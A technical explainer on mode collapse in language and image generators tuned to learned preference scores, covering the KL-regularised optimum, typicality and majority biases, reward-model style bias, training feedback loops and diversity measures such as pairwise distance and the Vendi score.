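# Detecting and repairing mode collapse in generative models tuned to learned preference scores

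## What it means to tune a generator to a preference score, and what mode collapse is

Mode collapse occurs when a generative model keeps producing the same few answers, pictures or ideas although other acceptable ones exist. It often follows preference tuning, a late stage of training in which developers adjust a working generator so that its outputs score well on a learned model of human taste. With mode collapse, a chatbot tells the same joke to nearly everyone who asks for one, and an image generator returns much the same face, pose and lighting each time a user repeats a request.

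The base model is the generator before preference tuning. It has learned to imitate a very large collection of text or images, and its outputs vary roughly as that collection does, including in quality.

### How a generator produces a sample

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. All the variety in the answers comes from these draws. A setting called temperature rescales the learned probabilities to make them flatter or sharper, but if training has put nearly all the probability on one opening line, a moderate temperature will still return that line.

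Diffusion and flow image generators draw most or all of their randomness at the start, as a field of pure noise. A network then removes the noise over a series of steps until a picture remains. In flow matching, the variant used in *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), training mixes a clean picture x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network learns to predict the direction from picture to noise, ε − x₀. Generation follows that direction backwards, from t = 1 to t = 0. These samplers usually add no further randomness, so the prompt and the initial noise together determine the picture. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a one-step prediction from the pure noise already shows the layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects. A healthy generator therefore produces a new composition when given the same prompt with new noise.

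Most image generators also have a setting for how strongly the prompt affects the output. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) trained a single network to predict both with and without a class label, by blanking the label at random in 10 to 50 per cent of training examples. At each sampling step, the method computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them by taking (1 + w) times the prediction with the label minus w times the prediction without it. An output generated from the empty prompt alone is called an unconditional sample. Raising the guidance strength w makes individual pictures crisper and the set of pictures more uniform. On small ImageNet photographs, going from w = 0 to w = 4 raised the Inception score, which rewards clearly recognisable images, from 53.7 to 260.2. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the whole generated set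 with real photographs and so also registers missing variety, improved from 1.80 to 1.55 at w = 0.1, then worsened to 26.2 by w = 4.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses exactly a simplified case in which the pictures for one prompt form several clusters and the unconditional pictures form one broad blob around them. Strong guidance pushes the clusters outwards, which exaggerates their features. It also concentrates probability around the single picture that the sampler reaches when it starts from all zeros. This concentration has a mathematical limit, and the large pretrained image models tested in the paper showed only a limited degree of it. Guidance can thus reduce variety even in a model that has not been tuned to preferences, so anyone comparing a tuned generator with its base has to hold guidance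 strength fixed or account for it.

### The tuning loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides preference tuning into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the generator against that reward model. For language, developers usually first fine-tune the pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample two answers to each of many prompts and ask people, or in some pipelines another AI system, which is better.

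The reward model is a network that learns from these choices to score any output. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual formulation, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, with equal scores giving even odds. Work on images uses the same approach, with reward models such as PickScore, which predicts which of two pictures people would choose. Some runs replace the learned score with a rule, as in GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear as described.

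There are several ways to do the optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples outputs from the current model. It raises the probability of outputs that score higher than a second trained network predicted, and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive for very large updates.

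Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the second network and compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. It tends to need many samples per prompt (64 in the original run) because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an output's credit depends entirely on the other outputs in its group.

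Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities.

GRPO works by comparing different outputs, but a flow generator's outputs vary only to a limited extent if it adds no noise after the start. Flow-GRPO, the first successful transfer of the method to images, therefore adds some randomness at each denoising step. It raised accuracy on GenEval from 63 to 95 per cent. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line since mid-2025. Preference tuning of image generators is now a large field, and it has its own collapse problem.

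Most of these methods include a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from a reference model. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence here is the average, over the tuned model's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference. The tuned model incurs a large penalty for outputs that the reference would almost never produce, and the weight β scales that penalty. The reference is the base model or, in most language work, a copy of it that has already been trained on example answers. The reference can change during tuning. The iterated version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets it to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty measures only how far the model has moved since then.

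Developers had two reasons for the penalty. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models in reinforcement learning often drift into nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues also expected it to maintain variety and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers, but it has only partly done so. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which variety fell substantially despite the penalty, and notes that a low β leaves plenty of room for collapse. Some recent runs omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trained a model to solve mathematics problems with software tools, dropped it to help exploration, which collapse also takes away.

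Developers often store the result of tuning in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base weights frozen. The tuned generator is the base model plus the adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the base model. This is convenient when repairing a collapsed model, because the base model, with its wider distribution, is still available on disk or even in memory.

### What counts as collapse

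Suppose a user asks a model ten times for a joke about coffee, and nine times gets the same one, perhaps with different wording, about the coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. A mode is a group of outputs that a user would regard as the same answer, picture or idea, so nine of these ten outputs belong to one mode, even though many other coffee jokes exist. Within-prompt diversity is how much a model's outputs differ across repeated runs of the same prompt.

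In practice, mode collapse varies in severity. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for a random persona 10,000 times, more than a tenth of the personas were named Astrid. An image generator with mode collapse produces similar pictures from different initial noises under the same prompt, as Bao and colleagues describe.

The best-known example comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 metaphors for time from each of 25 language models and reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed that description. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, followed by a long tail of other metaphors, including pickpockets, glaciers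 and candles. However, much of the tail came from answers that offered several metaphors, and among the 617 answers that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1 per cent. The models do concentrate on one metaphor, but they still produce others, and a mode that has become rare is easier to restore than one that has been lost.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as producing outputs that are more alike than those of the distribution the model should match. The comparison is needed because some prompts have only one acceptable answer, so repetition alone does not establish collapse. By this standard, some models vary too much on some datasets, which is called over-dispersion.

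Giving similar outputs for different prompts is a separate fault from giving similar outputs for the same prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows tuned image generators returning the same kind of person, style, layout and tone for quite different prompts. In fiction, the same fault appears as a recurring name, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models or Elias in those by several other models. A model can have either fault without the other. It might vary the plot every time but name every heroine Elara, or give each prompt a distinctive answer but repeat that answer whenever it gets the same prompt. The two faults can also have different causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one pattern, Elias and his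 lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of an open model, so a preference score may have played no part in it.

A model can have either fault even when each of its outputs is good. The mugged coffee joke may be the model's best. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a typical run in which the reward improves, the KL divergence settles and every output scores well by itself, so evaluating outputs one at a time doesn't reveal a problem. Common benchmarks have the same weakness, because a model that always gives one good answer can rank first on accuracy or win rate.

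"Mode collapse" also has older and related meanings. In generative adversarial networks, a generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. Mode collapse occurs when the generator learns to map most of its noise onto a few outputs that pass as real; no preference score is involved. The similar term "model collapse" refers to the degradation that builds up when successive models train on text or images that earlier models generated, with the rare parts of the original data disappearing first. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, use "mode collapse" to mean looping and declining variety within one long text, which can be detected from a single output.

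### Why variety matters, and when narrowing is wanted

Many systems draw several attempts at a problem and keep the best, which helps only if the attempts differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that in mathematical proofs, a second sample along the same line of reasoning adds nothing. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. It also improved majority-vote accuracy over many samples, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. Training had apparently moved probability towards correct answers that the model could already reach, which helps a user who takes one answer but does little for a user who can check a hundred.

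Mode collapse also hinders further training. *PRISM* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning stalls when the model's attempts are all variants of one solution, because it works by selecting among those attempts and they now differ too little. A collapsed model is also a poor source of synthetic training data.

In creative work, the loss of variety harms the group more than the individual. A study by Doshi and Hauser found that AI help can improve the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike, so no single writer has a reason to object.

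Casper and colleagues cite evidence that tuned language models expressed a narrow range of political views. They argue that one reward model cannot represent a society whose members disagree, because it tends to favor the majority's preference where raters differ. Some preferences also concern the whole set of outputs rather than any single output. For example, a reward model that scores pictures of individual nurses one at a time cannot reward a balance between men and women across the set.

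But developers intend much of this narrowing. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half the public believes a misconception, a model should learn about it without repeating it in half of its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90 per cent confident in a "yes", which does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much variety makes responses random and unhelpful. The base model's full range of outputs includes errors and clumsy pictures, so a repair that restored all of it would undo the tuning as well as the collapse.

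## Why optimising a preference score narrows the output

The usual training objective narrows a model's output much further than developers intend. At common settings, its optimum puts nearly all the probability on a few outputs, even when others are almost as good. Biases in the preference data affect which outputs those are, and feedback during training can narrow the range further.

### The distribution that training aims for

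Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the base model, q(y) its probability under the tuned model, and R(y) its reward. Written as a sum over all possible outputs, reward minus the KL penalty is

J = Σ q(y) [R(y) − β log(q(y) / p(y))].

Taking −β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J = −β Σ q(y) log[ q(y) / (p(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ],

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The products p(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

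q*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then simplifies to

J = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).

Z does not depend on the tuned model, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best tuned model is therefore q*, which is the base distribution with every probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

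In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the already well-known formula for q* to examine whether a perfectly trained model would be diverse. They also show that each exact gradient step on J moves the model towards q*, so this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to fitting the model to that distribution. DPO has the same target, because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss by rearranging the formula for q*.

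Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single output with the highest reward, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as a theorem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which raters prefer one answer to another by 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the preferred answer slightly higher, so a model that maximises this score alone will always give that answer.

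### How far apart two outputs end up

For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels, which leaves

log[q*(a)/q*(b)] = log[p(a)/p(b)] + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

The first term on the right is the base model's relative preference for a over b, and the second is the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the base model gives both outputs the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring output is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely, so in practice a sampler would never return the second output.

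Only the ratio of reward to β matters here. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value such as β = 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the rewards of acceptable outputs differ.

In practice, training usually stops well short of the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with GRPO on ordinary user requests, the training reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and the average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The formula gives the direction in which training pushes the model, but the size of the change also depends on the length of the run and the learning rate.

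With the KL penalty, q* gives some probability to every output that the base model can produce, but that probability can be so small (10⁻⁴³, for example) that a user would almost certainly not see the output in ten million samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which is correct if collapse means a probability of exactly zero.

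The formula applies to individual outputs, but users care about modes, each of which may include thousands of wordings or pictures. Summing q* over a mode gives the mode's base probability multiplied by the average of exp(R/β) across the base model's outputs in that mode. When β is small, a few top-scoring outputs largely determine this average. A mode can therefore receive the most probability because one of its wordings scores unusually well, even if its typical wording scores no better than those of other modes.

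### Equal rewards, and the value of β at which two modes swap

If two outputs have the same reward, the second term disappears and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer that began 15 times as likely as another with the same reward was still 15 times as likely after training.

Exact ties are common in mathematics and programming, where a rule typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the base model solves a problem by a familiar method 30 per cent of the time, solves it by an unusual method 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. With a small β, the optimum removes the failures and divides their probability between the two methods in the same 15 to 1 ratio, so the familiar method rises to about 94 per cent and the unusual one to about 6 per cent.

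When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which output comes out ahead. The two have equal probability when

β = (R(b) − R(a)) / (log p(a) − log p(b)).

GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case with two good modes. The common one has reward 0.75 and log base probability −4.05, and the rare one has reward 1.0 and log base probability −5.95. They swap places at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The formula gives the following shares if one counts only these two modes:

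| β | Common mode, reward 0.75 | Rare mode, reward 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% |

Both modes keep at least a quarter of the total only while β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. This range would differ for another pair of modes or another prompt, so a single β cannot balance them all. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same equation to adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good outputs become equally likely.

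### Why forward KL is no general cure

The penalty in J is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's outputs. The forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the base model's outputs, so it becomes large when the tuned model rarely produces something that the base model often produces. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", so forward KL looks like the obvious remedy for narrowed output.

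GX-Chen and colleagues trace this intuition to a restricted setting. If one has to fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak and minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible model can represent both peaks, and then either divergence leads to the right answer. In preference tuning, moreover, the forward KL is only a penalty added to a reward, and the combined objective is not a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Its optimum is

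q*(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With equal rewards, this formula again leaves the base ratio unchanged. With unequal rewards, it separates outputs, but more gently than the exponential does. Take two outputs with base probability one half each and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the forward penalty gives a split of about 71 to 29, close to the 73 to 27 that the reverse penalty gives. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty leaves the second output with about 0.5 per cent, compared with 10⁻⁴³ under the reverse penalty, but a user would still see the first output about 199 times out of 200.

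Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the f-divergences, a wider family that includes both kinds of KL. For the members they analyse, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the tuned model still includes their ratio under the base model as a factor. An entropy bonus, which directly rewards the model for spreading its probability across outputs, removes the base model's influence when used alone. Even then, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap.

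Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think the choice of divergence matters more. They studied reasoning models that became better at solving problems in one attempt but worse at solving them in several, and their paper, *The Choice of Divergence*, presents a well-chosen divergence as a powerful and neglected remedy. The two positions are partly compatible. Changing the divergence does not make equally good outputs equally likely, but the difference between a probability of 0.5 per cent and one of 10⁻⁴³ could determine whether a rare method survives long enough for later training to use it.

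### Biases in the preference data

The argument so far holds even if the reward measures quality perfectly. In practice, the reward is learned from people's choices, and *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these choices show a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

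Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. Leaving out a noise term that cancels, they write the reward as

R(y) = U(y) + α log p(y),

where U(y) is true usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for q* gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(U(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power γ above 1, which increases the large ones relative to the small ones. Suppose four jokes are equally funny and the base model tells them with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At γ = 2, squaring these shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The most familiar joke gains share, and the rarest loses two thirds of its share. Without the bias, the four shares would not change.

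To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a large base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was clearly more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was clearly less typical. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

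This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Equally correct answers may differ in clarity or relevance, and the more probable answer may also be better written. Zhang and colleagues did not match answers on correctness in the four additional datasets, most of which lacked separate correctness ratings. GPT-4, rather than people, had labelled one of the four.

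The regression estimated α = 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, α must therefore be divided by 100, which gives a γ of about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and about 1.6 at β = 0.01. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would greatly overstate the sharpening, giving γ = 6.7 at β = 0.1.

Tuning also narrows the output when raters disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that it turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the standard reward model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one output to the other. Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential raises the odds to the power 1/β. If 60 per cent of raters prefer a to b, the odds are 1.5 to 1. With equal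 base probabilities and β = 0.1, the tuned odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so output a accounts for about 98 per cent of the answers.

When β is 0.1, an 80 per cent majority among raters becomes a 99.9999 per cent majority in the model's output. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β for language models at 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51 per cent majority grows to about 98 per cent. The output would match the raters' split only if β were 1 and the base probabilities were equal.

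The reference model seldom gives different answers equal probability, though. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models and found that the reference model usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since every additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. A minority opinion can therefore be at a disadvantage both because fewer raters chose it and because the reference model rarely produced it. This would happen even if the reward model represented the raters perfectly.

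Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 per cent disagreement rate between raters in a widely used dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If most raters correctly identify the better answer and the rest make mistakes, raising the odds to a high power works like taking a majority vote. But the objective treats careless clicks and sincere minority views identically, because both shrink the gap between the two answers' scores.

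### Style biases in the reward model

A reward model can also have biases that the raters do not share. Chen and colleagues examined HPS-v2.1, a network that scores a picture by comparing numerical summaries of the picture and the prompt. Generators tuned on its scores tend to produce smooth, glossy images. In one example, a prompt asking for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered picture that people scored low and HPS-v2.1 scored high. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy picture, which suggests that the original score included a bonus for gloss.

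The exponential magnifies such bonuses too. If gloss adds 0.05 to the score, then at β = 0.01 tuning multiplies the probability of a glossy picture relative to an equally good matte one by exp(5), or about 150. Because the bonus is the same for every prompt, the tuned generator gives portraits, landscapes and diagrams the same look. This fits the sameness across prompts that Chen and colleagues found, which led them to correct the direction of the reward rather than only reduce its strength. Unlike typicality bias, which can only favour what the base model already produces often, a style bonus can promote a look that was rare in the base model and that people dislike.

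### Feedback during training

Many methods train a model on samples that it has just produced. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, analyse a simple version for image generators. The model draws pictures and gives each a weight w that increases with its reward. It then trains on the weighted pictures and repeats the process. If the model learns each round perfectly, its distribution after N rounds is proportional to

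p(y) × w(y)^N.

As N grows, this distribution shrinks towards the picture with the highest reward. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, runs with no penalty for distance from the base model lost variety in this way. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes collapse as most severe when a model repeatedly samples from its own distribution.

A common choice of weight is w = exp(τR), where τ sets how strongly reward counts. After N rounds, the result is p(y) exp(NτR(y)), which is the earlier optimum with β = 1/(Nτ), so each round has the same effect as lowering β. With τ = 1 and a reward gap of 0.1, ten rounds make the better output 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a thousand rounds make it 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely.

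Some training methods, such as the iterated version of GRPO, reset the reference model between rounds. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, N rounds at a given β have the same result as one round at β/N. The total movement can therefore be large even if the logged KL divergence is small in every round.

Feedback can also separate outputs whose rewards are equal, which the formula for q* cannot explain. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer 1 or 2 at random, using a rule that gave both answers the same reward. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model had favoured. The rest settled on 2, so something during training must have determined the outcome.

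Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a model that has a separate adjustable score for each outcome and follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no penalty. Each score changes at a rate equal to the outcome's current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two good answers have reward 1 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and every other answer has reward 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.6. Their scores rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06, so the more common answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both have the same reward.

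As an answer becomes more common, it receives a larger share of the reinforcement. Chance differences in sampling early in a run could therefore determine which answer dominates. The effect weakens as training removes the bad answers, because the advantage of the good ones shrinks towards zero.

Sinha and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a grid world with four equally good regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. They regard a KL penalty as merely opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning. A strong enough penalty pulls the model back towards the base ratio, but at β = 0.001 the pull is weak. Without a penalty, nothing pulls the model back, because every division of probability among the tied answers earns the same average reward.

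DPO can also narrow the output in a way that involves no fresh samples. *ECHO* (2026) traces a collapse of vocabulary to a shift in the network's last internal layer that is the same at every position in the text and for both preferred and rejected answers. Because the shift affects both answers alike, it barely changes a loss that compares them. Once the shift makes one token more likely than those the base model would have predicted, the generated text collapses, but the model still ranks held-out pairs of answers correctly. Across the paper's runs, ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with the verdicts of an outside judge. Penalising the shift prevented the collapse at up to three times the original training budget, which is strong evidence that the shift caused it.

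### Telling the explanations apart

Xiao and colleagues stress that collapse occurs even with a perfect reward model, and Zhang and colleagues that it occurs even with perfect optimisation. Both can be right, because either mechanism can cause collapse by itself. They disagree about what would happen without the other cause. If raters had no typicality bias and gave equally good answers the same score, optimising the objective alone would preserve the base model's proportions among those answers. However, learned scores almost never tie, and a small β turns even meaningless score differences into large differences in probability.

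Rule-based rewards help to separate the two accounts. The experiment with 1 and 2 used no raters and no learned reward model, and the model still collapsed, so collapse does not require biased preferences. Such preferences may still matter for chatbots. The HelpSteer regressions measure a bias in ratings, but they do not show how much of any tuned model's collapse that bias produced.

Adding data offers another test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* distinguishes error caused by too few training examples from error built into the objective. Having too few examples can make a model either too repetitive or too varied, and this error shrinks as the data grows. Typicality bias and majority amplification are built into the objective, so they remain. More comparisons from the same raters only give a more precise estimate of the same skewed preferences.

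The mechanisms also differ in which outputs they favour and in what would change the result:

| Cause | Outputs that gain | Change that should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward gaps divided by a small β | Those with the top score, even by a trivial margin | Raising β brings back close competitors |
| Typicality bias | Those the base model already favoured | Ratings corrected for familiarity reduce the sharpening |
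| Majority amplification | Those that most raters chose, common or rare in the base model | Raters with different views shift the winner |
| Style bias in the reward model | Those with one look or tone, whatever the prompt | Another reward model produces a different look |
| Feedback between equally rewarded outputs | Usually the initially common one, sometimes another | The winner varies between random seeds |
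| Shared internal shift in DPO-type training | Text dominated by a few tokens | Penalising the shift restores normal text |

In a real run, several of these causes act together. If S(y) is the reward model's style bonus, the optimum becomes

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp((U(y) + S(y))/β).

Consider two equally useful answers that the base model gives in a ratio of 4 to 1. Let α be 0.1, and let the common answer also have a style bonus of 0.2. At β = 1, the ratio is 5.6 to 1, and the rare answer has about 15 per cent of the total. At β = 0.1, typicality bias squares the base ratio to 16 and the style bonus multiplies it by 7.4. The ratio is then 118 to 1, and the rare answer has less than 1 per cent. At β = 0.05, the ratio is about 3,500 to 1. Estimating both effects from actual ratings risks counting the same bias twice, since a 60 per cent majority may already include some raters' taste for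 the familiar.

Raising β weakens every bias in this formula, but it also weakens the effect of real quality. An answer whose usefulness is 0.5 lower than a good answer's becomes about 150 times less likely relative to it at β = 0.1, but only 1.6 times less likely at β = 1. The penalty scales all gaps in the score by the same factor, whether they reflect quality, familiarity, fashion or noise.

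## Measuring whether a model has collapsed

Metrics that score each output separately, such as average reward, accuracy or win rate, cannot reveal collapse because they don't measure how much outputs differ from one another. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a case from Pandey's study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

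A test for collapse has to sample several answers to each prompt and compare their spread with that of answers from the base model or from people.

### Drawing the samples

The test starts with prompts that were not used in tuning and that have several acceptable answers. A few prompts with only one right answer make a useful control, since even a model that has not collapsed should repeat itself on those.

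It is not always obvious whether a prompt has several good answers. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked this for competition mathematics. They asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, for four approaches to each problem and had a much smaller model try to solve the problem with each one. They kept the 469 problems for which at least three distinct approaches worked.

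It also helps to check that the prompts are new to the model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of language models with public weights and training data, on 15 tasks. They searched the training data for runs of 13 tokens from the test items. Six tasks had noticeable overlap, from 7 to 30 per cent, but their results followed the same pattern as the rest.

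The next step is to draw several samples per prompt. A set of n samples gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 samples give 66 pairs and 16 give 120. With 12 samples, each sample appears in 11 of the 66 pairs, so the pairs are not independent measurements. Precision depends mainly on the number of prompts, and error bars should come from resampling whole prompts rather than pairs.

A dozen samples are enough to estimate an average distance, but too few to find rare modes reliably. A mode that accounts for 5 per cent of outputs has a 46 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples, and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

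All models compared need the same sampling settings. For text, these include the temperature, the length limit and top-p, which limits the choice of each token to the most likely ones whose probabilities add up to p. For images, they include guidance strength and the number of denoising steps, and each model should start from the same list of initial noises. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They deleted the reasoning that some models write before answering, so that only the final answers were scored.

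The next step is to compute distances between outputs within each prompt, then average over prompts. Pooling outputs from all prompts would mix repetition with ordinary differences between topics. The spread across prompts is useful alongside the average because a model can produce varied outputs for most prompts but collapse on a few.

The distance between a model's outputs is hard to interpret without a reference. The base model is the usual reference, and the ratio of the tuned model's distance to the base model's shows how much variety remains after tuning. Human answers to the same prompts are a better reference if they exist, because the base model may itself be too repetitive or too varied.

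The last step is to score the quality of the same samples, preferably with a measure that tuning did not optimise. Automatic judges are a weak guide on open-ended prompts. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 annotators for each example, and found that reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that were similar in quality but divided the annotators. A judge may therefore mark down an unusual answer that many people would like, so people should provide some of the ratings.

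### Distances and effective numbers

Most measures begin with an encoder, a network that turns a text or picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs:

D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over pairs with i < j.

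The diversity of generated pictures can also be measured by the average distance between pairs. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two such distances in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*. LPIPS compares a vision network's internal responses to two pictures, and DreamSim compares features adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to an aesthetic score using two established methods that follow the reward's gradient, the pictures reached high scores but became much less diverse and matched their prompts much less closely.

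The Vendi score converts the pairwise similarities among n outputs into an effective number of different outputs. Dividing the n × n similarity matrix by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1 and describe how the variation is divided among independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

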